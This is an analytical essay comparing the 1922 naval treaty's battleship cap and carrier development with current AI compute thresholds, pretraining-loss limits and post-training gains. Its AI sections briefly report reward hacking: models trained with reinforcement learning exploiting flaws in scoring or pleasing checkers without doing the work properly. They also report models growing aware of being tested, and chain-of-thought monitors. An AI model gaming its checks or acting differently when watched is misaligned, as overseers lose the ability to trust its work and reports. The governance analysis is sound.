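Without the treaty, the US Navy would still have had at least one carrier. In 1919 Congress authorised *Langley*, and that summer the General Board called aircraft "an essential arm of the fleet", according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*. The Navy's interest in carriers therefore came before the treaty, but Congress did not authorise a ship built as a carrier from the start until 1929.

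Britain sent the Americans the plans of its first purpose-built carrier in 1917, and Van Tol wonders whether they would have copied the British. American designers sketched carriers of up to 35,000 tons in 1920, which suggests that they wanted something much larger. Copying the British might also have been a mistake. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine* explains that by 1920 the British had settled on carriers with two hangars and two flight decks, which turned out badly. The two navies had stopped sharing information by the time of the treaty, which probably kept the Americans from making the same mistake.

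Without the treaty, the United States would probably have entered the 1930s with many more big-gun ships, and its carriers would have been *Langley* and perhaps one or two others. Under the treaty, it had two very large, fast carriers from late 1927, more than six years before *Ranger* joined the fleet. Those six years of practice are American naval aviation's clearest gain from the battleship cap.

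### One treaty, five navies

All five powers signed the same treaty, so any differences between their carrier fleets that weren't due to the different tonnages it allowed them must have had another cause. The table compares the fleets when the treaty expired.

| Power | Carrier allowance, tons | Carriers in service, end of 1936 | Where it expected to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | 3, besides *Langley* | The Pacific, with few bases |
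| British Empire | 135,000 | 6 | European waters and the Far East |
| Japan | 81,000 | 4 | The western Pacific, with island airfields |
| France | 60,000 | 1 | The Mediterranean and the Atlantic |
| Italy | 60,000 | 0 | The Mediterranean |

Italy is the clearest evidence that the battleship cap was not enough to cause the rise of the carrier. It had the joint-lowest battleship allowance and was allowed to build two full-sized carriers, but it completed none. Its air force controlled military aviation from 1923 and could reach much of the Mediterranean from airfields in Italy, Sicily and Libya. Italy began converting the liner *Roma* into the carrier *Aquila* only in 1941, after British carrier aircraft had crippled its battle fleet, and never finished the conversion.

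Britain had the most carriers and the most experience, but still fell behind. In 1918 it had merged its army and naval air services into the Royal Air Force. Irwin (2000), reviewing Hone, Friedman and Mandeles's *American and British Aircraft Carrier Development, 1919-1941*, calls this a hostile takeover of naval aviation and agrees with them that Britain lost its lead because of it. The air force believed in long-range bombing. It opposed larger carrier air groups because it would have had to pay for the aircraft. Officers also had better chances of promotion in bombers. By 1939 most British naval aircraft were cloth-covered biplanes that flew at little more than 100 knots.

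In *Naval Air Operation*, Tsukamoto partly blames the treaty for leaving Britain with its old carriers while Japan and the United States converted large new hulls. Van Tol instead blames Britain's budget, and the treaty's terms support him, since they let Britain replace its early carriers whenever it had the money.

Strategy also mattered. Britain had to prepare for Germany and Italy as well as Japan, and it expected its carriers to operate within range of enemy airfields. It therefore gave its later carriers armoured flight decks, which made them harder to sink but meant smaller hangars and fewer aircraft.

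The United States came close to combining its air services, as Britain had. Irwin counts about 17 bills in Congress that would have done so. The Harding and Coolidge administrations blocked the idea, and in 1921 the Navy gained its own Bureau of Aeronautics, which Rear Admiral Moffett ran until his death in 1933. A 1925 law reserved command of carriers for aviators, which gave ambitious young officers a reason to learn to fly.

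The Navy also used war games and trials to learn what carriers could do before it owned many. In games at the Naval War College, Captain Joseph Reeves concluded that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could have in the air at once. In 1925 Moffett gave him command of *Langley* to test this. His crew began pushing each plane forward to the bow after it landed, instead of moving it below, and raised a wire barrier behind it so that the next plane could land at once. Parking aircraft on deck let American carriers operate more of them than British or Japanese carriers of similar size.

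Reeves worked this out on a converted coal ship that Congress had authorised more than two years before the treaty. The most important American advance in carrier operations of the 1920s would therefore probably have happened with or without a treaty, although the Navy needed *Lexington* and *Saratoga* to show what the advance could achieve with 70 or 80 aircraft.

Japan offers the best evidence that limits on ships pushed money into aviation, though the timing does not suggest that the battleship cap was the cause. After 1922 its navy put most of its effort into cruisers and submarines and comparatively little into aviation. David Evans and Mark Peattie, in *Kaigun*, their history of the Japanese navy, see a change in the late 1920s, as the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga* joined the fleet. Then the London treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but not aircraft. In 1931 the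 navy's total budget fell by 23.8 per cent while its spending on aviation rose by 9.1 per cent, so aviation's share must have risen from about 12.5 per cent to 17.9 per cent. Aviation spending then grew by more than 30 per cent in each of the next three years.

Much of that money did not go to carriers. Tsukamoto describes how Japan developed long-range bombers, with a combat radius of 650 miles, to attack the American fleet from airfields on Japan's Pacific islands. The navy wanted carriers too, but it saw them as one of several ways to wear down the Americans before the battleships met.

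### Did the limits on carriers hold them back?

The treaty capped carriers as well as battleships, so if carriers were bound to overtake battleships anyway, it might have delayed them. Van Tol says that treaty limits left the US Navy with too few carriers to practise using several together. But he also finds no compelling evidence that the Navy would have built more in the 1920s and 1930s without the treaties, because Congress was so reluctant to spend money on defence.

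The second answer fits the numbers better. At the end of 1936, American carriers in service took up 80,500 tons, or 60 per cent, of the country's treaty limit. *Yorktown*, *Enterprise* and *Wasp* used up nearly all the rest, but none was finished before the treaty expired. Congress waited until May 1938 to authorise more carrier tonnage, and the Navy did not lay the keel of the next carrier, *Hornet*, until September 1939. The limit made *Wasp* smaller than the Navy wanted, but it cannot explain the long delay before *Hornet* was started.

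The Naval War College did little work in the 1930s on fighting with several carriers at once. A shortage of ships doesn't explain this either, because the college could have used war games, as it had for single carriers in the 1920s. Van Tol finds the gap puzzling, especially since Reeves by then commanded the whole fleet.

Japan was closer to its limit. By its own declared figures, it had 69,300 tons of carriers in service at the end of 1936, or 86 per cent of its allowance, and *Sōryū*, then under construction, would use almost all the remainder. Within eighteen months of the treaty's expiry, Japan had started its two best carriers, *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, each of about 25,700 tons. It could not have fitted either into the old allowance without scrapping another large carrier, so the cap probably did limit Japan's carrier building.

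Some delay in building carriers may have been useful. Carrier aircraft improved so fast that the General Board advised in 1937 against buying a large stock of them. The ships became outdated more slowly, but Britain had designed its early carriers before anyone knew how to run sustained air operations, and it could not afford to replace them. The United States might have had the same trouble if it had built five more carriers in the early 1920s.

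### The return to battleships

Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington limits expired. The table shows how many battleships and large carriers the five powers started from then until the end of 1940. It leaves out ships converted from other types and includes several that were never finished.

| Power | Battleships begun | Large carriers begun |
|---|---|---|
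| United States | 8 | 1 |
| Britain | 7 | 6 |
| Japan | 4 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 1 |
| Italy | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 10 |

Navies started more than two battleships for every carrier, so they probably had not decided during the fifteen years of the cap that the carrier was the better weapon. Admiral William Sims, a former president of the Naval War College, had written in 1925 that "the fast carrier is the capital ship of the future", as MacDonald quotes him, but the US Navy's construction did not reflect his view.

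The table somewhat exaggerates the preference for battleships. The treaties had stopped navies from replacing their battleships, so most were more than twenty years old by 1937, and some of this building was overdue. American orders were also more balanced by 1940. That year the Navy ordered eleven carriers of the new *Essex* class, though it did not lay the first keel until 1941. But it also ordered more battleships, including five of the *Montana* class, which would have been its largest ever.

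Historians still dispute whether this was foolish. Hone, Friedman and Mandeles defend the American battleships as prudent, since Japan was building them too and nobody could yet prove that carriers were better. Irwin notes that other historians see a navy run by gunnery officers who were preparing to fight Jutland again. Hone and his co-authors have the stronger case for the mid-1930s, when few carrier aircraft could threaten a battleship under way. The General Board's recommendation to speed up battleship building after Pearl Harbor is harder to defend.

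Even officers who understood carriers were cautious. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) cites guidance from 1939 in which Admiral Ernest King, a qualified pilot who had commanded *Lexington*, warned against using carriers for sustained attacks. In August 1942, as head of the Navy, King rejected the General Board's battleship programme and gave priority to carriers. A shortage of steel plate that year also favoured carriers. The Navy made this choice eight months into a war, and more than five years after the battleship cap had ended.

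### How aircraft improved

In the early 1920s, the General Board said it would be unwise for a sea power to trust in "mere theories as to the future development of new and untried weapons". It had good reason to be careful. Van Tol explains that the bombs of the 1920s could not sink a large warship, and that naval aircraft could not have carried bombs powerful enough to do so. Torpedoes could sink one, but to drop a torpedo the pilot had to fly low, straight and slowly towards a ship full of anti-aircraft guns, which was nearly suicidal.

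The table compares three American torpedo planes. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) gives the ranges and loads of the later two. All figures are approximate, and range depends on load and speed.

| Aircraft | Engine, horsepower | Top speed, mph | Load, pounds | Range with load, miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DT-2 (1922) | 450 | 100 | 1,800 | 290 |
| Devastator (designed 1934) | 900 | 205 | 1,000 | 700 |
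| Avenger (designed 1939, flown 1941) | 1,700 | 270 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Torpedo planes' engine power and range roughly quadrupled between 1922 and 1941, and their speed rose by a factor of 2.7. Their load hardly changed, because a 1922 plane could already lift a torpedo. The newer aircraft could attack from much further away and spend less time under fire. A 1922 plane with a range of 290 miles had to fly out, find its target and return, so its carrier would have had to come within perhaps 100 miles of the enemy. In poor weather or after dark, battleships could close much of that distance in a few hours.

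The dive-bomber made an even greater difference. It dropped its bomb at the end of a steep dive, which made it harder for gunners to hit and far more accurate than a bomber flying level. By 1941 the American Dauntless could carry a 1,000-pound bomb several hundred miles and return.

The treaty played a small, accidental part in the development of the Dauntless dive-bomber. The US Navy had kept *Ranger* small to save carrier tonnage, which left the ship unable to operate torpedo planes. In 1934 the Bureau of Aeronautics therefore asked manufacturers for a new dive-bomber to give the ship a serious means of attack. Northrop won the competition, and a modified version of its aircraft became the Dauntless. The Navy would surely have bought better dive-bombers eventually, since it held a new competition about every three years, but *Ranger* gave it a reason to want one in 1934.

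Most of the progress had other causes. Designers moved from biplanes to streamlined monoplanes, and engine makers got more power out of air-cooled engines. The Bureau of Aeronautics encouraged this by paying for engine development and then inviting firms to build aircraft around the new engines. Airlines also wanted better engines and airframes, and van Tol notes that the commercial industry often adopted new technology before the Army and Navy did. None of this required a limit on battleships. At most, the cap could have left the Navy a little more money for it.

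### What the battles of 1940 to 1942 showed

On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 Swordfish biplanes from the British carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto. They torpedoed three of Italy's six battleships, one of which never returned to service. The British lost two planes. The Swordfish was one of the slow, cloth-covered planes that had made British naval aviation look backward, so Taranto shows that a navy did not need the best aircraft of 1940 to cripple battleships at anchor in the dark.

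The evidence at sea was mixed. In May 1941, Swordfish torpedo bombers from the carrier *Ark Royal* jammed the rudder of the German battleship *Bismarck*, but British battleships still had to catch and shell it before it sank.

On 7 December 1941 six Japanese carriers sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor. The aircraft hit all eight battleships in the harbour and sank four, and the Japanese lost 29 planes. Six of the eight battleships later returned to service. None of the American carriers was in port, and Jones argues that the attack made carriers the Navy's main offensive weapon "by default". Like Taranto, it was a surprise attack on ships that could not manoeuvre.

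Three days later Japanese aircraft found the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* at sea off Malaya, with no fighters to protect them. About 85 bombers sank both ships and killed 840 men, and the Japanese lost only a few aircraft. This was the first time that aircraft alone had sunk capital ships that were under way and able to fight back. But the bombers had come from airfields on land, as Tsukamoto points out, so the attack proved that aircraft could beat battleships but did not prove that carriers could.

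The Battle of Midway, in June 1942, showed what carriers could do to each other. Dive-bombers from *Enterprise* and *Yorktown* fatally damaged all four Japanese carriers in the battle, three of them within minutes. Dive-bombers from the third American carrier, *Hornet*, hit none. The Americans lost *Yorktown*. Japan had brought battleships, including the enormous *Yamato*, but they never got within range of the American carriers. The American carriers also sent out 41 Devastator torpedo planes, which scored no hits, and only a handful returned. The old objection to torpedo attacks on well-defended ships still held for the Devastator, which was designed in 1934.

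Midway also involved a good deal of luck. Jones describes poor coordination between the American squadrons and too few fighters to protect them. By the end of October 1942 the United States had lost four of the seven large carriers it had when it entered the war. It needed until early 1944 to develop the radar, radio, formations and procedures that let many carriers fight as one force. By the end of the war it had completed 17 more large carriers, eight light ones and 77 small escort carriers, according to Hone and his co-authors.

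### How much of the change the cap explains

Of the seven large carriers that fought at Midway, only *Akagi* and *Kaga* were built on hulls that the treaty had let Japan convert instead of scrapping. *Sōryū*, *Hiryū*, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* were new ships that their navies had planned to fit within their carrier allowances, and *Hornet* was built after the limits had ended. None of the large carriers that the United States completed during the war needed a treaty exemption or the hull of a cancelled battlecruiser.

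The cap affected what navies learned more than how many carriers they had. Without *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, American officers would have had only *Langley*, a slow ship with a small air group, until *Ranger* arrived in 1934, and no large, fast carrier until *Yorktown* in 1937. They would have had about four years before the war to learn how to use such ships, instead of fourteen. The Navy also drew on its work with the two converted ships when it designed the *Essex* class. With ten years less practice, the US Navy might well have lost at Midway or not dared to fight there.

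Without the cap, navies would probably not have kept relying on battleships for long. By 1941 Britain, Japan and the United States all had carrier aircraft that could damage or sink battleships, and the war would have exposed that weakness. The cap probably brought forward the large carrier by five to ten years in the United States and by somewhat less in Japan, which already had the carrier *Hōshō* and more money to build. It is hard to find any lasting gain for carriers from the cap in Britain, France or Italy.

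## What do current AI rules and proposals count, and what do they leave out?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States use training compute to decide which developers must test their models and report on them. They do not limit how large a model can be, and they do not count the compute used to run a model once it is deployed (inference compute). The nearest equivalent to the Washington tonnage cap is a proposal for voluntary limits that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that none will cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. A limit on pretraining loss alone would leave post-training and inference compute unrestricted.

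### How three laws count training

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to the National Law Review. The California law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 and takes effect in January 2027.

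These numbers mean little without a rule for what counts toward the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, explains that most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run. If a law counted only that run, a developer could add any amount of reinforcement learning without getting closer to the threshold.

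All three laws count more than the original training run. The European total includes computation on any activity "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The Act's examples are pretraining, generating artificial training data, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. The Act does not name reinforcement learning, but its general wording clearly covers it. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York amended its law to follow California's definition, so the same stages count there.

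The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, which already puts it over the European threshold. Its developer could use another 4 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning before the model reached California's threshold. Moving computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning would not help the developer avoid either law, because the total would stay the same.

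Once a model is on the market, running it (inference) adds nothing to the total, even if its developer lets it reason ten times longer over each answer or runs a thousand copies on one job. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that the compute used to serve all of a popular model's users can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Inference does count when it is part of training, as in reinforcement learning, where the model has to attempt each task many times.

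### What the laws require above the line

| Law | Line, FLOP | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Use after release | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Count | Does not count | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Count | Does not count | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
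| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Count | Does not count | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |

None of these laws bans a model merely for being large. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but only because of the risk it poses. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is safe enough to escape the extra duties despite its size, and the Commission can impose those duties on a smaller model it considers just as capable.

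California places extra requirements on companies whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the California Department of Technology. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

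The law's main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the state checks their claims. It adds that this arrangement has already inspired laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Their closest naval equivalent is the 1936 treaty's requirement to announce new ships, which did not by itself stop anyone from building them.

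Thresholds of this kind probably shift little development effort to other kinds of systems, because writing reports and running tests costs a small fraction of what a 10^26 FLOP training run does. The larger danger is that the thresholds become outdated and stop covering the models that matter.

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. California made its definitions harder to change. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but amendments removed that power, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The Department of Technology instead advises the legislature on whether the definitions need changing. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

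California may go further under recommendations it released on 18 November 2026. These would let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The proposals, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are not yet law. The cap would limit a way of using AI, regardless of how many FLOP went into the model.

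### A limit based on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, pretraining. If he is right, the best way to track progress is to measure how well models predict. The usual formula is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

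OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured it on internal computer code that it keeps out of the training data. The losses in the table come from Pachocki, and most are listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the formula, and the probability is a geometric average.

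| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki expects models in that last range to be harder to audit and more aware of when someone is testing them. He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would not go past the first limit until they reached a concrete safety milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Further limits would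 follow. Pachocki does not specify the level of the first limit in the passage.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the company's most important publication in some time. On 30 November he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay supporting limits. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. The Rupture Brief points out that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. The Washington treaty had no inspectors either, but foreign observers could see a battleship in a shipyard, whereas nobody outside a company can see its pretraining loss unless the company publishes it.

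The proposal does solve one problem with counting FLOP. A company that trains more efficiently can build a stronger model without using more computation, but the model's loss will still fall. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, speaking personally, who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

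### The limitations Pachocki concedes

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists and assesses the four difficulties Pachocki names with his own measure.

The first is that different companies' scores are hard to compare. Each company splits text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, the first scores 0.90 and the second 0.75, so the second looks far more advanced. The diplomats at Washington had the same problem with tons and solved it by writing a common definition. OpenAI staff quickly pointed out that the token problem can be fixed too, for example by dividing by the number of characters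 instead. The companies would also have to use the same test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together fairly easily.

Pachocki also concedes that the score is detached from practical tests. A regulator cannot tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can break into a bank. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but the models' measured abilities have not sped up to match. Researchers disagree about why. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the steep fall is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its set of unseen code is small.

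Ord also worried that testing on code favors recent models, which train more heavily on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and other text, and found that the type of text made little difference to his results. This removes some of the doubt about using code, but it can't show whether OpenAI's own curve is accurate.

The third difficulty is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. It can't reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. Until the minimum is known, it is hard to judge how much room for progress a given limit leaves.

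The last difficulty, and the most serious for a cap, is that the measure leaves out progress outside pretraining. Developers take the score before they apply reinforcement learning, and letting the model reason before it answers does not lower the score. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, asked whether OpenAI really meant to allow all post-training. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome the limit, because it would slow development somewhat and give companies an agreement they could add other limits to later.

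### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to basing a limit on loss alone.

One objection is that it misses reinforcement learning, which Pachocki had already conceded. Kaplan supported this with data, including examples of OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss but very different scores on Anthropic's capability index.

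He also argued that companies could game the measure. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that at once. Subtler cases would be harder, such as a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at a time and so does worse on a test of predicting one. Similarly, the American constructors who left up to 3,000 tons of each new carrier out of its treaty tonnage could point to a clause that arguably allowed it. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could easily sabotage its own score but thinks most other measures would be even easier to game.

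Kaplan's third objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining will work harder on reinforcement learning, which he warned "may be a more dangerous path". Pretraining mostly teaches a model to imitate text. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, or to please the people who check its work without doing it properly. A cap might therefore produce models that are no weaker but harder to trust.

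This is a serious argument, but it doesn't show how large the shift would be. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to use reinforcement learning, and many would be doing more of it in 2027 even without a cap. The cap's additional effect would come from the researchers and machines it freed from pretraining. Some of that redirected effort might achieve little, just as the American plans for cruisers with flight decks came to nothing.

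Both men also work for companies that could gain from the choice of measure, much as the British and the Americans at Geneva each backed a cruiser plan that suited their own fleet. Kaplan would rather base limits on several tests of finished models, with independent evaluators working inside the companies. Don't Worry About the Vase had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic favoured capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

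### Most new Claude models fall below California's line

In its reply to OpenAI, Anthropic also revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that many used considerably less and that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Kaplan attributes the low compute use to rapid progress in training methods and concludes that compute has become an inadequate guide to what a model can do.

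These models therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is probably still covered, because the law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold. However, the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods might not.

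Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, and its largest may well exceed 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the company's Fable and Mythos models probably do, and guesses that the first version of Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26. His earlier estimates are a reason for caution, since he had also put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 and now thinks that several of them were below 10^26, which would make his figure at least three times too high for those models. Outsiders evidently can't measure training compute well, so a regulator has to rely on what companies report or inspect their records.

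Anthropic supports a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the European figure. That would cover many models that are now exempt, but it too would become outdated. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* estimates that better methods have the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months. At that rate, a given level of capability would need only a tenth of the computation after 30 months, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about that much progress.

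### Efficiency is not the same as displacement

The models below 10^26 are evidence that companies have become more efficient, not that they moved effort out of a limited category. California counts both pretraining and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, and their totals were still below it. Epoch AI calls this kind of gain "software efficiency", meaning that better methods reach the same capability with less training compute.

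A navy could likewise improve a 35,000-ton battleship by fitting better engines and better instruments for aiming its guns. The stronger ship would still be a battleship and use up 35,000 tons of the allowance, whereas a submarine used up none. Lowering the tonnage limit could have offset the better engines, but it would not have limited submarines and might have encouraged navies to build more of them.

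A compute threshold and a limit on loss have nearly opposite weaknesses:

| How a developer improves a model | Total training compute, as the laws count it | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient pretraining | Missed, since the model needs fewer FLOP | Caught, since the loss falls |
| More reinforcement learning | Counted | Missed |
| Longer reasoning or better scaffolding after release | Missed | Missed |

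A rule could use both FLOP and pretraining loss, which Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows. Such a rule would cover the first two routes at least partly, but it could still miss efficient reinforcement learning, which uses few FLOP and does not change the pretraining loss.

A cap on loss would also let companies at the limit build up more efficient training methods without using them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out this problem with limiting pretraining from Kaplan's reply. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal those methods, or that a company could apply them all at once when the limit rose and quickly catch up. They would prefer to restrict research into better pretraining methods as well, but that restriction would be much harder to define and check than a maximum loss.

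## How much capability can post-training add to the same pretrained model?

Post-training can add a great deal of capability. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI raised its models' score on one capability index by 22 points with almost no change in pretraining loss. Since 2024, the best models have typically taken about a year and a half to gain that much. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, scores at a fixed loss have risen about half as fast as the best score. A cap on pretraining loss, such as the one Pachocki proposes, would therefore probably slow progress without stopping it. How much it would slow progress is uncertain, partly because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026.

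### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A newly pretrained model continues text, so when given a hard mathematics problem, it may produce a guess, a flawed solution or a list of further problems, since its training data contain all of these. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that post-training lets the model access the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

Developers often begin post-training by having the model imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning then repeats the following steps many times:

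1. The developer sets a task whose result a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass certain tests.
2. The model makes several attempts. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A checking program gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The training process adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

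In a common version, the direction and strength of the adjustment depend on

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the task.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The model becomes more likely to write the tokens in the two successful attempts and slightly less likely to write those in the other six.

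Attempts in which the model breaks a problem into steps, or goes back to fix an error, succeed more often. Training therefore makes these habits more common, even if no developer wrote an example of them. After enough rounds, the result is a reasoning model. Microsoft AI (2026) ran this kind of training for thousands of training steps to build MAI-Thinking-1. It trained separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for programming and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety.

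Reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the pretrained model can already do. If a model attempts a task eight times and fails every time, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has an 8 per cent chance of at least one success in eight, compared with 57 per cent for a model that succeeds once in ten. Developers can help a weaker model by allowing more attempts, starting with easier tasks or giving partial credit, but these require more computation or work.

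Reinforcement learning also provides sparse feedback. Pretraining corrects the model's prediction at every token, while a pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit of information about an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. Companies nonetheless turned to reinforcement learning after a long period of scaling up pretraining. OpenAI had increased its pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 increased it another tenfold, but OpenAI soon retired that model.

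Some developers now use more computation for post-training than for pretraining. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model as for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, reports that post-training Composer 1.5 took more computation than pretraining had.

### Models with nearly the same loss

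In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared models with similar losses but very different abilities. The scores below are on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. Lorica gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | No |
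| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | No |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 | Optional |

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, says the losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 match because OpenAI built all three on the same pretrained model. It says OpenAI also used that model for the GPT-5 series, and it credits post-training alone for 18 months of improvement. OpenAI's published losses fit this account. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase points out that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

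GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o through pretraining instead. Its loss was 0.028 lower, so the typical probability it assigned to the correct token was 41.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for GPT-4o. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o but 12 points lower than o3.

That result does not make pretraining unimportant, because GPT-4.5 never had o3's reinforcement learning. If the gains from GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's reinforcement learning simply added up, a model with both would have scored about 159. It might have scored more, since a better pretrained model succeeds at more of the tasks it practises on, or less, if both methods improved the same abilities. If better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive, a cap on loss would also reduce what companies gain from post-training.

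The Claude models improved less. They gained 3 points between versions 3.5 and 3.6 without adding extended reasoning, and another 7 with version 3.7, which could reason at length before answering. So post-training can help without turning a model into a reasoning model, though most of the gain here came with reasoning.

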